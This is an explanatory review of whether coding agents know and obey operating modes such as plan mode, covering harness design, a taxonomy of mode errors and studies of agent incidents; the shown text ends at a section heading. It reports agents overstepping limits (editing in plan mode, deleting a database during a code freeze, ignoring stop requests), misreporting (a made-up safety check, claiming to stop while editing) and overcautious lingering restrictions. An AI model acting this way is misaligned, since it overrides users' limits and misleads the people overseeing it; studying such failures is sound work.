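# Whether language model agents know and obey their current operating mode

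## What an operating mode is and how an agent is told about it

An operating mode is a setting that changes what an AI agent may do for part of a working session. The most familiar is plan mode, in which a coding agent may read a program and propose changes but may not change anything until the user approves. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of planning in spreadsheets, lists Claude Code, Visual Studio Code, Cursor and Cline among the coding tools that have adopted plan mode. Other products have modes in which the agent answers questions without changing anything, or asks before each edit. A user who turns on such a mode expects it to stay in force, but whether it does depends on how the setting reaches the agent.

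### The loop around the model

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it repeatedly chooses actions and receives the results. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, provides tools and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way.

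Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test (a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result) is failing. The harness can offer the model one tool that reads files, one that edits them, and one that runs commands in the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. For each tool, the harness sends the model a tool definition with a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters. The definition of Codex's shell tool, for example, has parameters for the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit.

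The model responds with a tool call to read the test file. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The harness reads the file, appends the contents to the input and queries the model again. The model then calls a tool to read the function under test, and perhaps another to run a shell command that runs the test and prints the error. The cycle stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. In this example, it writes that the test fails because the function rounds each price before adding the prices up.

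A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is marked as such, comes near the start. It is followed by tool definitions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and the results of tool calls. In OpenAI's system, each message also has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and it has to fit the model's output as well as its input. Long sessions reach this limit because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. The harness then replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

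The model keeps no record of the session between steps. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the harness re-sends the full context with every request, including the oldest messages and tool results. The user experiences one continuous conversation, but the model reads the whole context again at each step, and the context keeps getting longer. If a fact about the session is missing from the context, the model can at best guess it.

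### From text editors to agents

The word "mode" comes from older work on user interfaces. Larry Tesler spent part of the 1970s at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center trying to rid text editors of modes. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, he recalled his 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for a while, belongs to no single object and serves only to determine how the system interprets what the operator types or clicks. *The Smalltalk Environment* (Tesler, 1981) explained why he wanted to remove modes. In many systems of the time, typing D could replace the selected character with a D, insert a D in front of it or delete it, depending on the mode, and experts as well as beginners made mistakes as a result.

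Jef Raskin, another interface designer, included the user's attention in the definition of a mode. By Raskin's definition, which DePaul University's *Modes* reproduces for students, an interface is modal with respect to a gesture when its response to the gesture depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state. On this view, a person who has just pressed Caps Lock is not in a mode until they stop thinking about it. The definitions differ slightly, and Raskin remarked in section 3-2, *Modes*, of *The Humane Interface* (2000) that even interface professionals had disagreed about what a mode is.

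Both definitions carry over to agents. Tesler's applies almost literally, since in plan mode "fix the test" ought to mean "propose a fix for the test". OpenAI wrote that rule into the instructions for Codex's own plan mode. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a change to the product's open-source code, requires the model to treat a request for execution as a request to plan the execution. Raskin's definition is useful because it separates the state of the system from what the operator has in mind. In a text editor, the operator who may lose track of the mode is the person at the keyboard. An agent adds a second operator, the model, which issues the edits and commands and can also proceed as if it were in a different mode.

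For agents, an operating mode is a lasting but reversible state of a session that changes which actions the agent may take, whatever the task. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the manual page for a coding and database tool, describes two such modes. The "default operating mode" gives the agent full access to files, the shell and the database. In Plan mode, the agent cannot write files and may run only read-only shell commands and database queries.

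A task, such as repairing the test, ends when its goal is met, whereas a mode stays on until somebody changes it. Under OpenAI's instructions for Codex, plan mode stays in force through any number of user messages, even ones phrased as commands. In some products, though, a request can both set a task and change the mode. For example, a user of Google's Gemini CLI can enter plan mode by asking for a plan in ordinary words.

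Unlike an operating mode, a persona changes the agent's manner but not the actions it may take. Claude Code has "output styles" of this kind. The harness delivers a change of style as a message in the conversation, as it does with plan mode, so the model has to tell from the wording alone which message is about manner and which is about what it may do.

Unlike a mode, a permanent policy cannot be switched off. Anthropic notes in its guide to Claude Code's modes that a rule denying a tool applies in every mode. Permissions are narrower than modes, because a user may approve one command or one tool without changing anything else. Anthropic describes the mode as a baseline and the individual permission rules as a layer on top. In practice the two terms overlap, because Anthropic calls its modes "permission modes" and several of them differ only in when the agent must stop and ask. But a mode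 can forbid an action that the software would permit, and this mismatch is the source of much of the trouble with modes.

### Where a mode can live

The simplest way to set a mode is through the text that the model reads. The harness adds a mode instruction, which names the active mode and states what it forbids or requires. Nothing else changes, so the edit tool is still available and will change the file if the model calls it.

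A mode can also be set through the tools an agent is given. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes how Google's plan mode limits the agent to tools for reading and searching, and lets it modify no files except its own plans. Kumar and colleagues arrived at a similar design after first trying a single agent with instructions for both planning and carrying out plans. In early experiments, that agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet in plan mode, or to edit the plan while executing it, though they do not report how often. They then built two agents with a shared conversation history: a planning agent with no tools or instructions for editing the spreadsheet, and an acting agent that can read the plan but not rewrite it.

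Removing tools can require more computation, though. Model providers save computation by reusing their work on the start of a request when that part exactly matches an earlier request, and the tool definitions sit near the start. Bolin lists changing tools mid-conversation among the operations that prevent this reuse. A tool list also can't allow some uses of a tool and forbid others. Snowflake's plan mode allows `git status`, which reports on the state of a project, but not `git commit`, which records a change to it. Both are shell commands, so an agent with the shell tool can attempt either, and a designer who wants to allow only one must check the command in each call.

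That requires enforcing the mode outside the model, with controls that work regardless of what the model understands. A permission gate is a check in the harness that allows a tool call, blocks it or prompts for approval before it runs. Anthropic describes a sequence of these checks for Claude Code, one of which applies the active mode. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a command can read, write or reach while it runs.

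Designers often use several of these places for the same mode. At the start of a session, Codex inserts a message that describes the sandbox and the rules for asking permission. The sandbox applies to shell commands whether or not the model follows the message, but the message spares the model from trying commands that the sandbox would block. The message also covers external tools that the user has connected, which run outside the sandbox.

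### What the harness stores and what the model reads

The harness stores the mode as a variable with a value such as "plan" or "normal". The user can see the mode, usually in a status bar, but the model has access to neither the variable nor the status bar. It can determine the mode only from its input, through a mode instruction, the available tools, or the error message returned when a gate refuses a call. If the harness changed the mode without adding anything to the context, the model could not detect the change until a call unexpectedly failed or succeeded.

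Harnesses therefore announce changes in a way that allows earlier computation to be reused. When the approval mode or the sandbox changes, Codex leaves the earlier message as it was and appends a new one in the same format. Claude Code also appends its plan mode instructions to the conversation, and switching modes changes neither the system prompt nor the tool definitions. Appending saves computation, but it leaves every superseded announcement in place. In the session with the failing test, announcements accumulate as the user starts in plan mode, switches to normal mode for the repair and then switches back.

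| Step | Stored value | What the context holds about the mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user turns on plan mode and asks why the test fails | plan | An instruction not to edit |
| The agent reads the files, runs the test and explains the rounding error | plan | The same instruction, with file contents and test output after it |
| The user switches to normal mode and asks for the repair | normal | The old instruction, then a notice that plan mode is over |
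| The agent edits the function and the test passes | normal | Both messages, and the record of a successful edit |
| The user switches back to plan mode and asks about a second failing test | plan | All of that, then a new instruction not to edit |

At the last step, the stored value is a single, unambiguous word, but the context holds two instructions not to edit, a message lifting the first, and an example of an edit that did what the user wanted. To act correctly, the model has to treat the most recent announcement as the one in force. A human reader would find that easy, but the model starts from the whole document at every step and has to get it right each time.

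### Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025

Much of an operating mode can rest on text alone. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined Claude Code's implementation to find out what the feature did beyond what a user could achieve by typing "make a plan first". He had assumed that the tools themselves became read-only, but they did not.

When the agent entered plan mode, the harness inserted a fairly short predefined text and left the system prompt unchanged. The text said that plan mode was active, that the user did not want execution yet, and that "you MUST NOT make any edits". It also banned the use of any tool that was not read-only, giving configuration changes and commits as examples, and said that it took precedence over all other instructions. It then suggested a workflow in four phases: understanding the request, design, review,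 and a final plan. As the session went on, the harness repeatedly inserted reminders that the agent was in read-only mode.

The one exception to the prohibition was the agent's plan, which it was to write into a text file in a special folder. It seemed to do so with the ordinary edit tool. This made the rule harder to follow than a flat ban, because the model had to use the tool on that file and no other. Removing the tool would have broken plan mode, so only a check on the file's location could have enforced the rule from outside.

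The agent could also enter plan mode itself through a tool call, which had the same effect as the user pressing Shift+Tab. To leave, it called an exit tool. The harness then read the plan from the file, not from a tool parameter, showed it to the user and asked for approval. Ronacher thought this approval dialog was the one thing a user could not easily reproduce by prompting. According to its description, the exit tool was only for tasks that require writing code, never for research. So in the running example, an agent asked only why the test fails should answer the question and stay in plan mode.

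Ronacher concluded that there was "no other enforcement from what I can tell". But he habitually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted. He recalled that early on, plan mode had kept asking for approval despite this setting, so some kind of gate once existed. His article establishes what the model read and which tools it had, but it is weaker evidence about whether Claude Code would have blocked a forbidden edit in a session with ordinary permissions.

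Ronacher's account describes Claude Code at the end of 2025, and the product has changed since. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, plan mode blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Ronacher's account is still the clearest published description of a plan mode that relies mainly on written instructions.

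### Knowing, obeying and being able to disobey

In the last step of the running example, the user is back in plan mode, the second test fails for much the same reason as the first, and the agent explains the cause without editing the files. The user sees the same unchanged files whether the agent registered the mode and held back, lost track of the mode but had no occasion to edit because the user had asked a question, or tried to edit and a gate blocked the attempt.

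An unwanted edit is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have thought the session was in normal mode, or may have known the correct mode and edited anyway. When Kumar and colleagues used a single agent, its attempts to edit the spreadsheet in plan mode showed that it disobeyed, but not whether it had mistaken the mode. Splitting the agent in two removed the means to disobey, but did not show whether the single agent had known the mode. Whether agents know and obey their operating mode therefore involves three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the agent knows which mode is active, whether it obeys that mode, and whether it could disobey if it tried.

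## Kinds of mode error, in people and in agents

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, a mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode. The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a 1981 classification of action slips, in which people do something other than what they meant to do. He attributed mode errors to misreading the situation. The text-editor mistakes that Tesler described are mode errors.

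In 1983 Norman used the analysis to advise designers to avoid modes where possible, mark the remaining ones clearly, and give different modes different commands so that a command issued in the wrong mode does no harm. A plan mode that exists only as text does not follow the last recommendation, because the same edit call works whether or not the agent is in plan mode.

### Pilots and autopilots

A typist changes modes by hand, but an autopilot can also change modes without a new command from the crew, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation, argued in 1995 that this had changed the typical mode error from doing the wrong thing, as a typist does, to failing to step in because the automation has entered a mode that the pilot did not choose and has not noticed. Sarter and Woods used the term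 "mode awareness" for the ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. A pilot who loses mode awareness may encounter an "automation surprise", an action by the system that the pilot did not expect.

The crash of an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992 is a standard example of mode error. The aircraft hit a mountain ridge during its approach, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. Pilots of this model set the descent with a knob on the autopilot panel, and the active mode determined whether the number meant an angle or a speed. The approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute. In the other mode, the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft came down at about that rate. On the panel, the two settings differed by little more than a decimal point and a mode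 label.

Many retellings sound more certain than the investigators, who could not say for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. They thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected a wrong value, and very unlikely that the panel had failed. They also reported that the crew had changed their approach plan late, faced a sudden peak in workload and did not correct the descent rate. Airbus later changed the panel to display descent rates with four digits.

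So the investigators knew how fast the aircraft had descended, but not what the crew had believed about the mode. Accounts of agent failures usually have the same gap. But people investigating an agent have one advantage, because they can read everything the model read before it acted if somebody saved the context.

### Two parties who can be wrong

Both the user and the agent can be wrong about the agent's mode. Suppose that in the session with the failing tests, the user presses the mode key once too often and ends up in normal mode, but believes that plan mode is on. The user remarks that the second test needs fixing too, and the agent repairs the function. The agent has behaved correctly, but the user has had an automation surprise. The mode can also change without the user's command. For example, the version of Claude Code that Ronacher examined could enter plan mode on its own.

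Faulty software can also mislead the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe attack methods or weaknesses. In one report, a Visual Studio Code extension approved every shell command automatically, although the session was in a mode that required the user's approval. In another, a user complained that Claude Code's plan mode allowed edits and shell commands because it relied entirely on text, which matches Ronacher's finding. That complaint was about what the mode guaranteed, not which mode was on.

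Such reports can show that a failure happens but not how often, because nobody counts the plan-mode sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Six kinds of agent error

Agents' mode errors fall into six kinds, depending on what went wrong between the mode stored in the harness and what the agent did or wrote. Any of them could occur in the session with the failing tests.

| Kind | In the session with the failing tests | Evidence that would identify it |
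|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated mode text | The user switches back to plan mode, but no new instruction reaches the context. The agent reads that plan mode is over and edits the second function. | The context at that step holds no current mode instruction. |
| Misread scope | The agent leaves the edit tool alone, but runs a shell command that rewrites the file. | The agent names the mode correctly and describes the command as allowed. |
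| Overridden mode | The agent writes that plan mode is on, then makes the edit because the fix is only one line long. | The agent states the prohibition correctly just before breaking it. |
| Assumed release | The user comments, "Yes, that looks like the same bug." The agent treats this as approval and makes the repair. | The agent cites the user's comment as permission. |
| Lingering restriction | The user has switched to normal mode and asked for the repair. The agent writes another plan. | The context holds a clear release, and the agent still refers to the restriction. |
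| Misreported mode | The user asks whether the agent can change files. The agent answers that it cannot, though the session is in normal mode. | The answer contradicts the value stored in the harness. |

When the mode text is missing or outdated, the agent acts sensibly on what it has read. The error may come from a harness that didn't insert a notice of the change, or from a summary that omitted the instruction. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve the problem once an instruction is no longer in the context.

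An agent that misreads the scope knows which mode it is in but misunderstands what that mode covers. One report in their collection describes `pkill` and `kill -9` running in Claude Code's plan mode. Both commands terminate programs without editing files, so an agent could use them while believing it was respecting a ban on edits. But the report is a complaint that plan mode failed to block the commands, and it does not establish how the agent understood the rule.

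Overriding is the kind of mode error that most resembles disobedience. Another report describes an agent that used the edit tool on a source file while plan mode was active, but that agent may instead have lost track of the mode or taken an earlier message as permission to leave it.

An agent's statements before an action are stronger evidence than its explanations afterward. One Claude Code subscriber documented an agent that read and acknowledged the project's standing rules, then broke them, despite a 400-line rules file and 24 scripts that ran before tool calls. After an agent deleted three days of stored work against an explicit rule, it wrote that it gets focused on the problem and tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". The user's complaint was already in the model's context when it wrote this, so the explanation may be plausible but untrue.

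An assumed release starts with an ambiguous message. In one case, Claude Code deleted files and removed document content after repeatedly taking ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete. Similarly, an agent can take a user's comment on a plan as an order to build it. OpenAI tries to prevent this with its rule about requests for execution in Codex's plan mode. In a product where ordinary words can change the mode, the agent has to judge which messages are meant to do so. Agents can also receive instructions that users didn't mean to send. Claude Code users reported that the keystroke for approving a permission request also sent whatever they had half-typed in the message box.

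Obeying a restriction that has ended does less damage, because the agent only fails to do something it is allowed to do. It is still a mode error, since writing another plan would have been right in plan mode. A likely cause is the old instruction not to edit, which stays in the context after it stops applying.

Misreporting differs from the other kinds because the error is in a statement. Its main effect is to mislead the user, who then relies on a restriction that is not in force or works around one that does not exist. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that twice destroyed uncommitted work at startup and made up a safety check that had never existed. A user who believed in that check would have had less reason to make backups.

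### What the published taxonomies count

None of the large collections of agent failures was built around modes. The closest match is in *Babysitting AI Agents* by Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026). They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent departed from what its user expected, found 6,623, and sorted them into 23 categories. One category, "role boundary violation", covers an agent that acts outside its assigned role or operating mode, and their example is making changes while in plan mode. The nearest established research term they found for this category was "mode error", from aviation and human factors. In one post they paraphrase, a user wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the text.

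The category has just 52 cases, or 0.8 percent of the total, which probably undercounts mode errors. The classifier found only about two-thirds of the failures that human annotators identified. Mittal and colleagues also have a much larger category, "instruction violation", with 863 cases. It includes breaking an explicit rule such as "ask before editing", which is a rule that a mode imposes in several products. The same failure could therefore be categorized differently depending on whether the user typed the rule or selected it from a menu.

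The counts also don't indicate how common each failure is. When the researchers showed scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had encountered, the answers had essentially no correlation with the ranking on Reddit.

Two other categories in the same taxonomy describe opposite errors about permission. Under-escalation (276 cases) means taking a consequential action without asking, and over-escalation (81 cases) means asking when the agent should have acted. These overlap with assumed release and lingering restriction, respectively, but also cover agents that were never in a restricted mode. Survey participants rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at an estimated 1.93 on a five-point scale, and under-escalation as both serious and hard to notice. The researchers suspect that people post mainly about experiences that upset them. If so, lingering restrictions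 will be underrepresented.

Only the file-damage study separates instructions that the agent disregarded from instructions it could no longer read. Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. They labelled 38 as ignored and 28 as evicted, meaning the instruction was lost from the context when a long session was compacted, so at least ten reports have both labels. This distinction is the right one for modes, but most of the instructions they describe are lasting rules, such as always quoting file paths. Users' public complaints also seldom include enough of the session to show which label fits. A collection of file-damage reports will also miss agents that stayed restricted for too long and damaged nothing.

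Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted a broader set of 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. The most common, with 261 incidents, was overstepping, or "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A plan mode should prevent that kind of error, but no mode was on. Other cases have less to do with modes, such as an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait.

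Some of their smaller categories also overlap with mode errors. "Insufficient control", with 81 incidents, includes the Replit agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze. "Intervention or handoff failure", with 42, includes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email after its user told it to stop. "Accumulated behavioral drift", with 56, covers agents that move away from their intended role over repeated use, which may not be a mode error if the agent never had a mode. In one case, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to give its stock away.

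Mode errors in these incidents are hard to count, mainly because of gaps in the source material. Wang and colleagues note that incident reports rarely document details such as approval requirements consistently, so they recorded only whether the agent had low or high autonomy. That is too coarse to show what mode it was in. They also caution that their counts describe reported incidents, not how often failures occur in use.

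A complete record of the run would seem to solve this problem, but classification remains difficult even then. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, built a test for auditors, models that read the record of an agent's run and look for unsafe steps. It contains 596 runs with 978 risky steps in 12 categories, and no attacker is involved in any of them. Three of the categories concern the user's authority:

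- Action escalation turns a request to compare, draft or plan into buying, sending or deleting.
- Explicit violation breaks a stated limit, as when the user asks only for a draft and the agent sends the email.
- Boundary deviation applies a permitted action to the wrong object, such as an extra file.

Action escalation resembles editing in plan mode, but the benchmark defines it in two ways. The guide for human annotators defines it as upgrading a low-commitment task, while the prompt for the auditing models defines it as interpreting an ambiguous instruction aggressively without asking. An agent that books a hotel after a clear request for a comparison fits only the guide's definition. The difference matters for operating modes because it separates agents that override a clear limit from agents that assume the limit has been lifted.

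In HINTBench's main comparison, the best of 13 models scored about 37 out of 100 at finding the risky steps and naming their exact category, while trained people scored 73. The models did much better at judging whether a whole run was unsafe. The benchmark measures how well auditors detect faults in agents' runs, not how well the agents themselves perform. Most of its runs are synthetic, with faults that the designers inserted, so the number of faults of each type doesn't show how often agents commit them.

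The table pairs each kind of mode error with the closest published categories. The counts have different bases and cannot be added together.

| Kind | Closest published categories | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated mode text | Evicted instructions: 28 of 290 reports (Zhong and colleagues) | Mode changes that the harness never announced |
| Misread scope | Boundary violation: 261 of 695 incidents (Wang and colleagues) | Whether any mode was active |
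| Overridden mode | Ignored instructions: 38 of 290 reports (Zhong and colleagues); role boundary violation: 52 of 6,623 cases (Mittal and colleagues) | Whether the agent had the right mode when it acted |
| Assumed release | Under-escalation: 276 of 6,623 cases (Mittal and colleagues); action escalation (HINTBench) | Which message the agent took as permission |
| Lingering restriction | Over-escalation: 81 of 6,623 cases (Mittal and colleagues) | Whether the user had just lifted a restriction |
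| Misreported mode | Tooling misrepresentation, a false account of the available tools and features: 204 of 6,623 cases (Mittal and colleagues) | Statements about the mode itself |

### Damage that is not a mode error

Some of the worst accidents look like mode errors because the agent did something nobody had authorised. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code ran a command to delete everything in the current folder, which should have been a subfolder of build files. But the user had interrupted the session and the shell was no longer in that subfolder, so the command ran at the top of the project. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

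An action is a mode error only if it would have suited another mode, and deleting the whole project or the home directory would have been wrong in every mode. These agents were wrong about what their commands would delete. Zhong and colleagues classify 27 of their reports as incorrect tool use, in which the model understands the task but fails to use the tool properly.

Wang and colleagues describe another such case, in which Antigravity, Google's coding agent, was clearing the cache of a single project when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. An agent can correctly identify its mode, try to obey it and still cause this kind of damage. A reminder of the mode would not have corrected the agent's mistake about the command, but a limit on which folders the command could change might have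 contained the damage.

A fault in the harness can cause damage when the mode changes. Version 3.20.0 of Cline, another coding agent, deleted recently edited files when the user cancelled a task or switched from "Act" mode to "Plan" mode. The program's own code for reversing changes deleted the files, without any decision by the model, but to the user it would look as though the agent had started deleting files as soon as plan mode came on.

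## What it means for a model to know its mode

The claim that an agent knew its mode can mean four things: that the mode text was in the context, that the model could have stated the mode, that its internal activity encoded the mode in a usable form, or that its choice of action depended on the mode. An experiment can check each of these, so someone investigating why an agent edited a file in plan mode does not need to settle whether a language model can know anything at all. Researchers disagree on that question. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences.

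### A test for each sense

Suppose that at the end of the running example, with plan mode back on, the user writes that the second test needs fixing too. An experimenter could save the context at this point and make a second version that differs only in the final announcement, which now puts the session in normal mode. The edit tool works in both versions.

| Sense of "knows" | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
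|---|---|---|
| The mode text is in the context | Search the saved context for a current mode instruction | Whether the text had any effect |
| The model can state the mode | In a throwaway copy of each version, ask which mode is on | Whether the mode affects actions when nobody asks about it |
| Internal activity carries the mode in a usable form | Train a classifier to tell the versions apart from the model's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the action changes | Whether the signal decides the action in ordinary use |
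| The action depends on the mode | Run each version many times and count the edits | Whether the dependence is strong enough for the agent to obey |

The count of edits gives a simple measure of dependence:

D = P(edit | normal-mode text) − P(edit | plan-mode text)

An agent that edits in 95 percent of normal-mode runs and 40 percent of plan-mode runs has a D of 0.55. The mode strongly influences its behavior, but it still disobeys plan mode four times in ten. An agent that never edits in either mode has a D of zero. It obeys plan mode perfectly, but its obedience isn't evidence that it knows which mode is on.

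Experimenters have used this kind of swap on other questions. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of robot-control models, paired each of 256 scenes with several instructions and checked pixel by pixel that the image stayed the same when the instruction changed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small open models a toy file system in which the agent had to archive unlocked log files and never touch a locked one. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked.

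When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 of 114 pairs when the file was locked and in 18 when it was unlocked, so D was about 0.12. When it reasoned first, it moved the locked file in no pairs and the unlocked file in 45, and D rose to about 0.39. An experimenter who counted only violations would have seen a small improvement, from four to none, and missed the much larger change in how much the lock affected whether the model moved the file.

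### Stating a rule while breaking it

Models can often state a rule that they are not following. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested this in conversations that began with a rule for the whole conversation, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user then asked related questions without repeating the rule, and the experimenters checked whether a later answer still followed it. They tested seven models at depths of 3 to 12 turns and scored 875 outputs, of which 79 failed. For each failure, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 of the 79 cases (88.6 percent).

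The 70 cases make up most of the 79 failures but only 8 percent of all outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, although the cases' share of failures is similar without it (27 of 32). The scoring also counted an output as a failure if it followed the rule but answered the immediate request badly, so some of the 70 may not have broken the rule. The average success rate barely changed as the conversations grew longer, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12.

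Zhu and Yuan also ran a longer test with six models. At 50 turns, the models recalled every numerical rule but complied only 79 percent of the time. In all five failures, the model miscounted something within its response. A model that miscounts its own bullet points has followed the rule badly rather than ignored it. A ban on editing files requires no counting, so this result provides little evidence about plan mode.

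The pressure on an agent in plan mode looks more like that in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), where seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In one condition, the user kept making requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, the model was asked to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, and it nearly always did so correctly.

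Kruthof then counted how often a model under pressure restated the constraints correctly but finished with a proposal that broke or stretched at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 percent. The rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 classed about nine in ten of its flagged cases as stretching a constraint rather than violating it. Human ratings are stronger evidence that pressure has an effect. Raters found an outright violation in 7.7 percent of the proposals written in a single turn and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure.

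Kruthof points out that the restatement test does not measure memory, because the brief stayed in the context throughout. The test shows only that the model could still find the constraints and reproduce them. Similarly, if the mode instruction is still in the context, a correct answer to "which mode are you in?" shows only that the model can find and reproduce that instruction. Neither study ran the same conversations without the rule, so they do not show how much the rule still influenced the model. A model that breaks a rule in a third of its answers might have broken it in all of them if it had never been given the rule.

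Sometimes the gap between what an agent says and what it does comes from the wording of its prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents in a simulation with a budget and stock holdings. Their messages fitted the goal in their system prompt, but their actions drifted from it. The transcripts suggested that the prompt was ambiguous. With a more explicit prompt, GPT-5-Mini kept to the goal consistently, although most of the other models changed little. The agents with the vaguer prompt may have been acting on a different reading of the goal. Similarly, an agent can name plan mode and still run a forbidden command because it has misread the mode's scope.

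### Agents that announce a stop and keep editing

An agent can say one thing and do the opposite in the same turn. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor code, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. The user repeated the request for ten turns without naming anything to improve. The 60 Java projects were already clean; 50 were short algorithms and 10 were highly graded student homework. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454.

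The researchers used a keyword detector to find turns in which the agent declined further work or described the code as good enough, then checked whether the agent had edited the code in those turns anyway. On the homework projects, Claude Opus 4.8 had edited the code in 71.7 percent of these turns, more than twice the rate of any other model. On the algorithms, its rate was 24.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 4 and 16 percent for the three GPT models.

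The 71.7 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The detector searched for phrases, and a model could sensibly write "no further change is needed" just after finishing an edit. Jiang and colleagues report a precision of 0.72 for the detector, but they measured it against turns without edits. The other 28 percent of flagged turns, about 167 by their figures, are the ones they count as contradictions, so the precision doesn't measure how many of those contradictions were real. The homework figure comes from only ten projects, or at most 100 turns per model.

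No one in the study had forbidden the edits. The agent had decided for itself that the work was finished, and the user was asking for more. An agent that edits in that situation is giving in to a request, not breaking a restriction as it would be in plan mode. The study still gives a reason to check the files when an agent reports that it has stopped.

Being able to state the rules is not enough to make a model follow them, and in at least one model it was not necessary either. *StateWise* (2026) followed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, through 240 conversations in which the user added and withdrew constraints. In ordinary chat, the model followed 79 percent of the constraints in force. When a system prompt asked it to list the current constraints before each answer, its list matched the true one 0.3 percent of the time, and it followed the constraints less well. A single omission was enough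 to fail that comparison, but the lists also had serious faults, including invented constraints and no record of withdrawn ones.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

After an agent edits a file in plan mode, the user is likely to ask, "Why did you edit the file when you were in plan mode?" If the agent answers that it knew about the restriction and ignored it, that doesn't show it knew at the time. The user has just told it that it was in plan mode, that it edited the file and that the two conflict, so a model that had lost track of the mode could give the same answer. The same doubt applies to the OpenClaw agent's admission to its user, Summer Yue, after it deleted email against instructions.

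How much an admission proves can be written as a ratio:

P(admission | the agent had the mode right) ÷ P(admission | the agent had the mode wrong)

If an agent asked a reproachful question nearly always admits that it knew about plan mode, whether or not it did, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one and the admission is almost no evidence that it knew. An experimenter could estimate the probability of an admission from an agent that didn't know by deleting the mode instruction from a saved session, letting the agent make its edit, and then asking the same question. Any admission that it knew about plan mode would then be false.

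Mouseli and Moayedi found a further reason for caution using activation patching. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one lock, copied internal activity from one run into the other at chosen positions, and measured how much the output changed. When a lock had changed but the model followed the lock's old value, activity at the words of the question accounted for 74 percent of the difference in Qwen3-8B's answer about the lock and 83 percent in Qwen3.5-9B's. Activity elsewhere in the history accounted for most of the difference in the models' actions, at 81 and 86 percent respectively.

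These models form much of their answer while processing the question, but they take ordinary actions without being asked such a question first. Even a neutral question, asked before anything has gone wrong, may therefore produce knowledge that the model did not use when it acted. Both models are small and answered without reasoning, so the proportions may differ in the models behind commercial agents.

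*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can monitor and control their own internal activations. If a model can monitor some of its activations, its later report about an earlier decision might contain real information, which is a reason to take self-reports more seriously. Researchers would still have to show that this monitoring extends to the mode and that it still works when the model is asked a leading question.

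By contrast, reasoning written before an action can determine the action. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a locked file with reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with none when it used its own reasoning.

### Reading internal activity with a probe

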